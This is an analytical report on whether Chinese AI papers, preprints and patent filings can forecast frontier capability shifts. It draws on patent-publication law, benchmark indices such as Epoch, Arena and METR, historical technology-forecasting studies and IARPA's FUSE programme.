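# Chinese AI papers and patents as leading indicators of AI capability

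## What papers and patents record, and how AI capability is measured

Analysts who forecast advances in Chinese artificial intelligence rely largely on two public records, scientific papers and patent filings. Their methods come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authorship, which they extend to patents. They hope to find a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before what it helps to forecast, as building permits rise before the number of finished houses does. The idea drew wider attention in January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model and surprised financial markets, although it had already published a series of papers on its methods.

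China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford HAI. Nobody could have predicted from that share which laboratory would next release a strong model, or in which month. The figure also came late, because the newest patent data available for the 2026 report were from 2024, and each grant followed an earlier application.

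Forecasters mostly care about capability shifts, meaning releases that measurably change what the best AI systems can do, or that change the gap between countries or laboratories. These releases tend to be frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best measured performance when they come out. Many Chinese frontier models are also open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters.

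Fairly few Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and releases open-weight models with long technical reports. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains the Seed models. Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi also train their own.

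All of these are companies, and companies write a small part of the literature. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Yet industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. A count of papers therefore mostly covers the work of people who will not release the next frontier model, though they may train its builders or supply some of its ideas.

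### Papers and technical reports

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Outsiders can read it within days after its authors decide to post it, so preprints are the quickest scientific record. But authors choose when to post, and a company can hold a result back until its product is ready.

Conference papers take months to pass review, and by then the same text has often been online as a preprint. Stanford HAI warns that its latest figures for conferences and journals may reflect this lag. For 2024, it reports about 124,000 AI articles in journals and roughly 62,000 items each for conferences and preprint repositories. An analyst who adds these figures without matching titles risks counting some work twice, and one who waits for the conference version loses part of any early warning the preprint gave.

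Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, which it takes from the open catalogue OpenAlex, so its totals leave out work published only in Chinese. The main place to find Chinese-language articles is CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), a commercial database of Chinese journals and dissertations. For language models, the gap probably matters less than it sounds, because the leading Chinese developers publish their main technical reports in English. It may matter more for chips and for industrial or military uses.

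Laboratory technical reports describe a particular model's architecture, training and test results. They usually come out with the model or after it, so they can't help predict that release, though they may well help predict the same company's next model or a rival's copy. Disclosure is also voluntary. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. If Chinese companies did the same, their reports would contain less information about the models for which it is most useful.

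Single papers are hard to interpret, so analysts often group papers that share citations or have similar text into research clusters, and treat each cluster as one line of research. Clusters based on citations take time to form because papers take time to be cited. For the same reason, Stanford HAI's list of the hundred most-cited AI papers can change for past years.

### Patent applications, grants and utility models

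A patent application is a request for protection, and a grant is the patent office's decision to give it, so they need to be counted separately. The application is more interesting to a forecaster. Chinese law requires it to name the inventor and the applicant and to describe the invention clearly enough for a specialist to carry it out.

Outsiders have to wait to read a patent application, however. Article 34 of the patent law in force since June 2021 requires the patent office to publish an application for an invention patent 18 months after the filing date if it passes a preliminary check, or earlier if the applicant asks (China Justice Observer, *Patent Law of China (2020)*, bilingual text). Until publication, the office's staff must keep the contents confidential.

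The 18 months can start before the Chinese filing. An applicant can claim priority from an application for the same invention filed at home or abroad up to twelve months earlier. Under an older version of the implementing rules that WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) keeps online, the earlier date then generally counts as the filing date. A Chinese application that claims priority could therefore become public as little as six months after it reached the office.

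An application can be published before an examiner has checked whether the invention is new. The applicant has three years from filing to request substantive examination, in which the office tests for novelty, inventiveness and practical use. If the applicant doesn't request it in time, the application lapses. Only an application that passes becomes an invention patent, which has a term of twenty years.

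Utility models are a weaker right than invention patents, and many casual comparisons overlook them. They last ten years, and the patent office grants them after only the preliminary check. They cover the shape or structure of a product, so they can protect a server housing but not a method for training a language model. An applicant can file for both rights on the same day for the same invention, then give up the utility model when the invention patent is granted. A database that mixes the two may therefore hold two records of the same invention, one of which no examiner tested for novelty.

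Some inventions never appear in public patent records. Chinese patent law excludes "rules and methods for intellectual activities", so a mathematical idea can enter a patent only as part of a technical process. Inventions that touch national security follow separate secrecy rules, and the older implementing rules provide for secret patents. The public record is therefore thinnest in the area that foreign governments would most like to watch.

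Patents and papers also affect each other's timing. An invention counts as new only if the public, in China or abroad, did not know of it before the filing date. The law makes a six-month exception for a first presentation at prescribed academic conferences, but its list of exceptions does not mention posting a preprint. A careful company will therefore file its application before publishing its paper, although outsiders will still read the paper first.

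### Three ways to measure capability

A forecast needs something to check it against. Three public measures see wide use, and they disagree about what capability is.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, merges many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of component benchmarks at 41. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out, borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

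1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score about 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval around every other model's index score.

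The single scale hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four separate skills instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Epoch includes a model only when at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, and its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, acknowledges that smaller models are tested less consistently. A good model from a little-known Chinese laboratory could therefore go some time without a score.

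Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures which models' answers people prefer. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry system, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess, turns the votes into a ranking. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. On the usual Elo scale, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader in about 56% of the comparisons that produce a winner.

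Gaps of that size are unreliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, more than twice the March 2026 gap. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers can fit a model to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Votes also record preferences, which may have little to do with which answer is correct on a hard technical question. Arena can still give forecasters early signals, because unreleased models appear there under codenames, sometimes before they appear anywhere else.

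METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, an approach introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It does not mean that the model works alone for that long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in some 80 families, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

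The result is easy to grasp but rather imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The number also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that models manage only much shorter tasks in real work. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

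Coverage is the bigger problem for Chinese models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a log of additions. METR added R1, released in January 2025, on 6 March, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, only on 27 June 2025. The log runs to May 2026 and has no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR says it does not promise a complete record.

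Public scores also omit models that a laboratory has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises what METR found when it spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to unreleased models in its data. METR also cautioned that such an index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Dating a Chinese advance by its release may likewise place it too late.

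### What counts as a good signal

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) class bibliometrics as a form of statistical forecasting in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda drawn up with a panel of experts. They also say that a forecast's target should be specific enough for anyone to judge afterwards whether the forecast came true. A few terms are then enough to grade a signal against that target.

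In an invented example, an analyst watches 50 Chinese research groups for a year and raises an alarm whenever one suddenly publishes more on model training.

| | Released a strong model | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| No alarm | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The base rate is how often the event happens among all cases, with or without a signal, which here is 5 in 50, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that prove right, 4 in 12, or 33%. Recall is the share of real events that an alarm preceded, 4 in 5, or 80%. The signal is somewhat useful, since a group with an alarm is more than three times as likely to release a strong model as a group picked at random, but two in three alarms are still false. Someone who started from the five successes and checked for earlier signals would find one in four of the five cases, but would miss the eight groups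 that had a signal and did not release a strong model.

Lead time is the interval between a signal becoming public and the event it predicts. For a patent application, it is measured from publication, not filing. If an indicator gives correct alarms for four of five releases, but two of those alarms come only a week ahead, its useful recall is 2 in 5 for an official who needs three months to act.

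A forecast can also address whether an advance will come, who will make it, what technique they will use, and when. In 2024, a forecaster might have expected some Chinese laboratory to produce a strong reasoning model like R1 without predicting that it would be DeepSeek. Another might have named DeepSeek but missed the technique, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or predicted both correctly but got the date wrong by a year. Papers and patents also differ in which of these questions they help answer. A patent application names a company and describes a method but gives no launch date, while a national rise in papers on reasoning may help predict whether an advance will come but has almost no bearing on who will make it.

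The base rates also differ widely. At least one Chinese company is close to certain to release a better model within the next twelve months, so nearly any signal will look precise as a forecast of that. Moonshot AI is unlikely to release one in a particular month, and a signal whose forecasts of such a release were right even half the time would be remarkable.

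## Why research output might come before new capability

Analysts who expect early warning from papers and patents rely, often without saying so, on a theory about how inventions reach the market. In this theory, scientists discover something, engineers make it work, a company patents and sells it, and newspapers then write about it. If most technologies developed in that order, each stage would leave a public record before the next began. An analyst who saw the number of papers on a subject grow could then expect patents, and later products.

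### The sequence model

Watts and Porter turned the theory into a forecasting method in 1997. *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle* (Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen, 2011) describes how Watts and Porter matched the stages of research and development to sources in which analysts could count items. They used the Science Citation Index, which covers scientific journals, for basic research, the Engineering Index for applied research, patents for development, and newspaper abstracts for application. For the last stage, the effect on society, they proposed no count and looked at the issues that the press raised. In a clean case, they expected a topic to rise and then decline in basic research, follow a similar pattern later in applied research, and then show signs of development and use.

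According to *Identifying Emerging Nanoparticle Roles in Biosensors*, by Huang, Porter and Guo, Martino's *A review of selected recent advances in technological forecasting* (2003) paired the same databases with the same stages. Huang and her co-authors compared databases for one technology, nanoparticles in sensors that detect biological molecules. Papers in the scientific and engineering databases began to grow faster around 2004, and coverage in the business press around 2007, so they put the lag at about three years. This fits the idea that commercial interest follows research after a delay. But the basic and applied papers began to grow faster at the same time, whereas the model has one before the other, and the data stopped in mid-2008, little more than a year into the rise in press coverage.

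Economists doubted the underlying theory, the linear model of innovation, long before this. Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1994 that everyone knew the model was dead. It has survived partly because rival models, in which science, engineering and markets all influence one another, are much harder to measure.

### Tests of the order

Järvenpää and colleagues checked the order for three technologies: biodiesel, a fuel made from plant oils or animal fats; laser cladding, which coats a metal surface with another material; and the blue light-emitting diode (LED), a light source that researchers pursued from the 1970s. They searched titles and headlines up to 2008 in four databases, including Compendex, the successor to the Engineering Index, and noted the year each technology was first mentioned.

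| | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Citation Index | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
| Compendex | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the predicted order. Newspapers wrote about biodiesel in the same year as scientists did, and about the blue LED five years before the first patent. Järvenpää and colleagues think the order depends on how each technology originated. Laser cladding grew out of a scientific opportunity, while biodiesel used conventional methods and was a political subject early on. Buyers wanted blue LEDs well before physicists knew how to make good ones. They conclude that the sequence may hold for technologies that begin in science, but that an analyst can establish the order only afterwards, too late to use it in a forecast.

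Papers came first, or tied for first, in all three cases. The gap between the first paper and the first patent was 3 years for biodiesel and 13 years for each of the others. These gaps understate how long an outsider would have waited to see a patent, because the study dated each one by its application. The United States did not publish patent applications before late 2000, so an outsider would have seen the early ones only when the patent office granted them.

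The test also covers only three technologies, and it compares first mentions, although the model is about when activity peaks. Searching only titles also misses many records. Järvenpää and colleagues found 11 US patents with "laser cladding" in the title, while an earlier study that searched more widely, including European and Japanese databases, found 580 records.

*Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (Schmoch and Thielmann, 2012) summarises Schmoch's research on patent trends over several decades. In 22 of 44 complex technologies, patent applications rose to a peak, declined and then rose again. The first boom mostly reflected scientific exploration, and it ended when sales didn't repay the spending on research. The second followed a breakthrough that made specific applications practical. For industrial robots, the first boom peaked about 15 years after the first visible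 activity, and the second began about 10 years after that peak.

Some of this supports using papers as a leading indicator. Research output also had two periods of growth, and its turning points came before those in patenting. But research continued throughout, whereas under the simple sequence it would have faded as products arrived. And an analyst who used the surge in robot patents during the first boom to forecast a large market within a few years would have been wrong by a decade or more.

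The number of papers can also grow for reasons that have little to do with a coming product. In nanotechnology, Schmoch and Thielmann found that patent applications dipped slightly in 2009 while papers kept growing by about 9% a year. They attributed the difference to public money, which went mainly to universities and research institutes. They also found that countries outside the leading three, including China and South Korea, had a much larger presence in papers than in patents. They inferred that these countries had difficulty turning results into marketable applications.

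*How to predict the development of breakthrough technologies* (Verkruijsse, 2010), a master's thesis at Delft, is less favourable to the model. It covers 14 products, from nylon to Viagra, and divides each history into three periods: before market launch, between launch and large-scale production, and after that. Verkruijsse counted papers per year in the Scopus database and ranked the periods from 1 (fewest) to 3 (most). The average ranks were 1.43, 1.93 and 2.64, so the yearly count was usually highest once the product was already widespread. News coverage rose in nearly the same way.

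This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the search terms were brand names such as Kevlar, which chemists working on the fibre wouldn't have used before the company did. Scopus also returned an average of zero papers a year on aspirin in all three periods, which reflects gaps in the database rather than a lack of research. Still, the pattern is plausible. Verkruijsse cites Rosenberg on polyethylene, a plastic that companies used widely before anyone understood how it aged, cracked and corroded. Those problems led to a second generation of research, so the product came before many of the papers about it.

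AI as a whole roughly followed the expected order, with papers first and patents later. WIPO dates the boom in AI papers to around 2001, about 12 years before the surge in patent applications. It also found that the number of papers per patented invention fell from eight in 2010 to three in 2016, which it interpreted as a shift from theory to commercial use. But a 12-year lead across the whole field doesn't help predict what a particular laboratory will release in the near future.

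Analysts commonly forecast a date from such counts by fitting an S-shaped curve and extending it. They have to choose the level at which growth will stop, and the forecast depends so heavily on that choice that a curve can fit past counts closely and still give a poor date. For the biosensor papers, Huang and colleagues set the ceiling at 1,200 publications and got a close fit to the past. *Bibliometric data and actual development in technology life cycles* (2014) tested different ceilings for white LEDs and flash memory and found that they drastically changed the extrapolation.

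Some newer methods don't depend on a fixed order. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) extracts keywords from AI papers and scores each topic on attributes such as growth, novelty, collaboration and technological impact, using patents for the last. This may be a better way to find a rising topic, but not to identify which company will build a strong model with it.

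### Where frontier AI departs from the model

Research output is most likely to come before new capability when different people do the research and build the product, because they have to communicate through publications. In a frontier laboratory, the same team often does both. It can test an idea on a small model, use it in a large one and release the result within months, without publishing anything until the end.

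Public research sometimes follows a product. After DeepSeek released R1, outside researchers wrote many papers that tested the model, copied its training method or made smaller versions of it. A count of papers on reasoning would have risen steeply in 2025, after the capability shift it was meant to predict. Those papers could still help forecast the next round of models, since they show that a method has spread.

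Computing power also matters. Two laboratories can get different results from the same paper because one can afford a training run a hundred times larger. A method that helps little in a small experiment may help a lot at full scale, or the other way round. If a paper omits how much computing power was used, or how much the laboratory has in reserve, readers cannot tell whether it describes a minor finding or the basis of the next flagship model.

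Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that computer hardware is one of the few relevant trends that have been regular over a long period. They also describe a successful chess forecast, in which Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the best human player in 1997. Both examples use direct measurements of hardware or performance, not publication counts.

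Another problem with national totals is that one small team can matter more than thousands of others. R1's technical report has roughly 200 authors, a tiny fraction of the people who write AI papers in China, and it adds only one paper to any count. Järvenpää and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patent statistics underestimate how many small firms innovate. An indicator with that bias would be particularly likely to miss a company like DeepSeek.

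### What the delay costs

A paper or patent can come before a release and still reach forecasters too late. For patents the calculation is simple, because Chinese applications normally become public 18 months after the earliest filing date:

lead time = months from filing to release − 18

Patent applications are published 18 months after filing by default. If a company files six months before it releases a language model, outsiders will first read the application a year after the release. A new chip might take three years to go from filing to sale, in which case the application would become public 18 months before the chip went on sale. Patents are therefore much more promising as leading indicators for hardware that takes years to reach the market than for software released within months of filing.

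Meanwhile, capability keeps changing. If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(w/d) in w months. METR's first estimate of d, for the years from 2019, was about seven months. A d of four months represents a faster pace.

| Age of the information | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (a patent application when it becomes public) | 4.5 doublings, a factor of about 23 | 2.6 doublings, a factor of about 6 |
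| 4 months (a preprint when the model comes out) | 1 doubling, a factor of 2 | 0.6 doublings, a factor of about 1.5 |

Suppose the best models could handle ten-minute tasks on the day a company filed its patent application. By the time outsiders could read the application, the best models would handle tasks of nearly four hours at the faster pace, or about one hour at the slower. Readers of the preprint would learn of the method the day it appeared and have four months to act before the release. Over those four months, the length of task the best models could handle would grow from ten minutes to 20 at the faster pace, or to about 15 at the slower.

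These figures illustrate how quickly information can become outdated. They are calculated by assuming that a trend for the best models worldwide continues, so they don't measure Chinese progress. A factor of 23 also doesn't mean that the patented method is 23 times worse than current practice. A good technique can stay in use for years, so an old patent application may still help an analyst work out how a company trains its models, even if it is useless for estimating how capable those models are now.

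### Why laboratories publish, patent or keep quiet

Companies decide whether to publish a paper or file a patent, and their reasons vary between companies and over time. Publishing papers helps with recruitment, because researchers build their reputations on published work and may leave for a rival if their company forbids it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and openly releasing its work, and that doing so earned it respect and made it more attractive to staff.

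Companies that release open-weight models also have reasons to publish. Anyone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture, so the company loses little by describing it, and a clear report helps outside developers adopt the model. The weights don't reveal the training data or the many failed experiments, so an open-weight company is likely to disclose much more about architecture than about data. Chinese technical reports broadly fit this pattern.

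Companies have less reason to patent training methods than hardware. A rival can take apart a server or a chip and copy it, so the inventor has good reason to seek a patent. But a finished model shows few traces of how it was trained, so a patent holder would struggle to prove that a competitor had copied its method. Filing would also disclose that method to competitors. Trade secrecy is therefore often the better choice, and the most valuable training methods may never appear in patent records.

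Companies also file patents they never mean to use, sometimes to block competitors. Verkruijsse cites an estimate that only 40 to 60% of patents end up in innovations. In China, local governments also encouraged filing by paying companies and universities for patents, but in 2021 the national patent office told them to stop paying for applications and to phase out the remaining payments by 2025. Patents can also help a company qualify as a high-tech enterprise, which reduces its corporate income tax from 25% to 15%. Järvenpää and colleagues warn that companies may hold back applications until a more favourable policy begins and then file them in a surge, with no change in the underlying research.

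The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese laboratory that describes its hardware in detail could expose a supplier or prompt stricter rules, so it has reason to be vague about its chips, which are what outsiders most need to know about. The same laboratory may be glad to publish methods that save computing power, because doing so makes the controls look ineffective. If it does both, foreign readers will probably overestimate how much of its progress came from better methods and underestimate how much came from chips.

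### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

American laboratories mostly became more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. A delay that long can move a paper from before a model's release to after it. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, until then the main American advocate of open-weight models, would need to be careful about what it released openly.

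OpenAI withholds basic details of several of its largest models, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and described their architecture. It disclosed little about their training data.

The main Chinese developers published more. DeepSeek spent a week in February 2025 releasing code from the systems it uses to train and run its models. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's R1 model that put the cost of its reasoning training at $294,000, excluding the much more expensive base model. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded its R1 preprint from 22 pages to 86, so the fullest account of the method came about a year after the model. Moonshot AI released the weights and a technical report for Kimi K2 in July 2025.

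Alibaba published a technical report on the Qwen3 family in May 2025 and released the weights of many of its models, but did not release those of the larger Qwen3-Max, which followed in September. If other Chinese companies also keep their strongest models closed, analysts will have fewer papers about the best systems than about the second-best ones.

These differences affect any comparison between the countries. China's share of detailed technical reports could rise just because American developers disclose less, with no change in either country's capabilities.

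### What a fall in publication means

A lack of published papers has been a sign of secret research before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that their governments had made the work secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right about the secrecy, but he could not have learned from the missing papers how far the Americans had got or when they would finish.

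A drop in a Chinese laboratory's output is harder to interpret, because companies also lose staff, run out of money and change their plans. An analyst first needs to check that the drop is real. Järvenpää and colleagues point out that publication counts can grow just because a database adds journals, and they can also shrink for reasons such as slow indexing or restricted foreign access to Chinese databases.

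The best next step is probably to check where the authors now work. If a laboratory has cut its research, some of them will soon publish from other companies or universities. If it has become more secretive, many will still work there but stop publishing. If an analyst thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and guesses that a laboratory keeps most of its authors in 80% of cases of secrecy and 30% of cutbacks, finding that they have stayed raises the probability of secrecy from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. That is a useful shift, but the laboratory could also have kept the same people and moved them from research to products.

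The subjects a company still publishes on help to separate these cases. A company with trade secrets to protect has most reason to stop publishing on training methods and data, but can keep publishing on safety tests or medical uses. A general cutback should reduce papers on all these subjects. Delayed papers may also show their age, because they compare results with models that were current when the experiments were run. If a laboratory's new preprints used to include comparisons with models two months old, and now include none newer than eight months old, the laboratory has probably started to hold papers back.

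Job advertisements, purchases of computing power and later releases also help show whether a laboratory that publishes less has cut its research. If it is hiring, renting more chips and still improving its models, it is very unlikely to have given up research. But releases take time, and for a while they can draw on work the company did before a cutback. Patent applications might eventually show whether research continued, if the company kept filing.

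## Statistical forecasts tested against later outcomes

Much of the evidence that papers can give early warning of a technology comes from histories that researchers wrote after the technology had succeeded. A stricter test is to make many forecasts from one year's data, wait, and count how many come true. FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), a US intelligence programme that ran from 2011 to 2017, aimed to make such forecasts possible. Its first manager later helped to publish one of the largest tests of this kind.

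### FUSE and its accuracy threshold

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted its FUSE program to give two to five years' warning of emerging technologies. The teams IARPA funded had to search many disciplines, in both English and Chinese, for groups of related papers and patents that were about to become important. The aim was to point analysts to areas that deserved a closer look, so some false alarms were acceptable.

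Success proved hard to define. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), by Klavans, Boyack and the programme's first manager, Murdick, describes several attempts. One approach compared a system's ranking of document groups with expert opinion, and another checked whether the technical terms it ranked highly came into wider use. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled. Scores also changed with the cut-off for calling a topic emergent, and information from later years leaked into the data the teams used to train their systems.

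Analysts also needed a score they could understand, so FUSE borrowed one from weather forecasting, the Critical Success Index:

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct alarms, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) is the number of events with no alarm beforehand. Suppose 200 research topics surge and a forecaster raises 300 alarms, of which 100 are correct. The other 200 alarms are false, and the forecaster misses 100 surges. Precision is 100/300, or 33%, recall is 100/200, or 50%, and the index is 100 / (100 + 200 + 100), or 25%.

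According to Klavans and colleagues, meteorologists score roughly 25% on this index when predicting major storms three days ahead, and 25% became the threshold for forecasting research three years ahead. That score is better than it sounds because the index gives no credit for correctly predicting that nothing will happen. If 5% of topics surge and a forecaster flags 5% of topics at random, the index is only about 3%. The index can never be higher than precision, because its denominator also includes missed events.

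None of the FUSE teams fully met the programme's accuracy requirements while it ran.

### Growth in 100,000 research clusters

Klavans and colleagues tried to meet the threshold across all of science. They used citations to sort around 40 million papers from the Scopus database into research clusters. They did this twice, getting 91,726 clusters from data up to 2012 and 104,677 from data up to 2018.

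For each cluster they calculated its share of all the papers published in a year, so that growth in the database itself wouldn't look like growth in the topic. They then found the year in which that share had peaked, and measured yearly growth from the peak to a target year three years after the forecast:

growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them)

A cluster had "exceptional growth" if its share of the literature grew by more than 8% a year. The threshold comes from an old business rule that markets growing by 10% a year are promising. Because the literature as a whole grew by about 2% a year, a cluster whose share grew by 8% had roughly 10% more papers each year. To qualify, a cluster at its peak when the forecast was made therefore needed about a third more papers a year by the end of the three years, which is a much more ordinary event than a capability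 shift.

They tested ten possible predictors and kept four. They rescaled each one so that its units were standard deviations from the average cluster, then added them up with these weights:

| Predictor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | How recent the cluster's papers from the past ten years are | 0.473 |
| Stage | How recently the cluster's share peaked | 0.292 |
| Top journals | How many of the year's papers appeared in the 250 leading journals | 0.113 |
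| Change in reference vitality | Whether authors have begun to cite newer work than they used to | 0.100 |

In 2014, for example, the cluster on software-defined networks, in which software controls how data moves between machines, scored 5.03 on paper vitality, 3.47 on stage, 3.12 on top journals and 0.54 on the change in references. Its weighted total of 3.80 was the highest in computing, and the cluster's share then grew by 45.9% a year.

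The two predictors with the largest weights both measure whether a topic is already growing. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those at their peak that year went on to exceptional growth. Of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier, only four did. Predicting exceptional growth for every cluster at its peak, and ignoring the other predictors, would have caught 82% of the cases with a precision of 18%, for an index of about 17%. The full formula does better, but it relies mostly on the fact that growing topics tend to keep growing, so it is less suited to ideas that have hardly appeared in print.

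The results depended heavily on small clusters. When Klavans and colleagues included every cluster, neither version reached 25% in any year. A cluster with five papers needs to grow to only seven to count as a surge, so chance has a large effect. When they left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers, the 2018 version passed in every year they tested, and the 2012 version passed in all but three. Those three were the year the clusters were made and the two years before it, and Klavans and colleagues couldn't explain the drop.

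Leaving out small clusters is reasonable if the aim is reliable statistics, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants early warning, because a new technique starts with few papers.

#### Information from the future

The high scores of the 2018 version are also weaker evidence than they appear, because its clusters were built partly from information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. To place papers from 2010, the algorithm used 69 million references in those papers and 39 million citations from later papers. Later citations can help group scattered papers into one topic, so a cluster may exist partly because the topic grew. Klavans and colleagues estimate that later citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to a different cluster each year. But they did not measure the effect on the forecasts, and they consider forecasts fit for use only if they were made after the clustering.

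The 2012 version allows such forecasts for 2013 and 2014, and it passed the threshold in both years. Even these are not quite forecasts in the ordinary sense, because Klavans and colleagues chose the weights based on which clusters had surged after 2013 and 2014, then tested the formula on the same years. With only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, they are unlikely to have fitted much noise, but they acknowledge that hindsight influenced which indicators they kept.

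They also set the number of alarms at one and a half times the number of clusters that later surged. Recall is about one and a half times precision in every field, so each field apparently got its own quota. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess how many computing topics would surge by 2017, and a wrong guess would have lowered precision if it was too high or recall if it was too low.

With those advantages, six of nine broad fields met the standard in 2014. Computing was among the best. In the 2012 version, 172 of computing's 3,261 larger clusters surged, a base rate of 5.3%. The formula had a precision of 43% and a recall of 65%, for an index of 35%. For computer vision and language, the part of computing closest to modern AI, precision was 51% and recall was 77%. The formula did much worse in social science and sustainability research.

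Boyack and Klavans (2022) published data on 20,747 clusters and 81 possible indicators, under a contract with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Boyack reports that accuracy on these clusters rose from 32.2 to 39.6 when he used more indicators and a separate formula for each of 26 fields. He picked the two best of 123 indicators in each field. With so many candidates, some will fit past data by luck, so the gain needs checking on later years.

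### What the AI forecasts contained

Eight of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores in 2014 surged by 2017. They included the cluster on the internet of things, which grew by 54.8% a year, and the one on direct communication between mobile devices. The other two, on monitoring household appliances and on saving energy in mobile networks, fell well short of surging.

None of the ten was about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. In 2014 researchers published early work on attention, which became the basis of the transformer, the design used in nearly all language models today. Such work may have belonged to a lower-scoring cluster, since the formula produced about 260 alarms in computing. The forecasts were right about which topics would attract more papers, but an official who read only the top of the list would have learned about wireless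 networks and missed the decade's most important development in AI.

The 2018 list is closer to the subject because it covers computer vision and language. Its top ten clusters include generative adversarial networks (a way to produce realistic images), convolutional neural networks, image captioning, few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and word embedding (representing words as numbers). Chinese institutions published the most papers in five of the ten clusters, and American companies did in four. Klavans and colleagues did not score the list because they needed data for 2021, which were not yet available.

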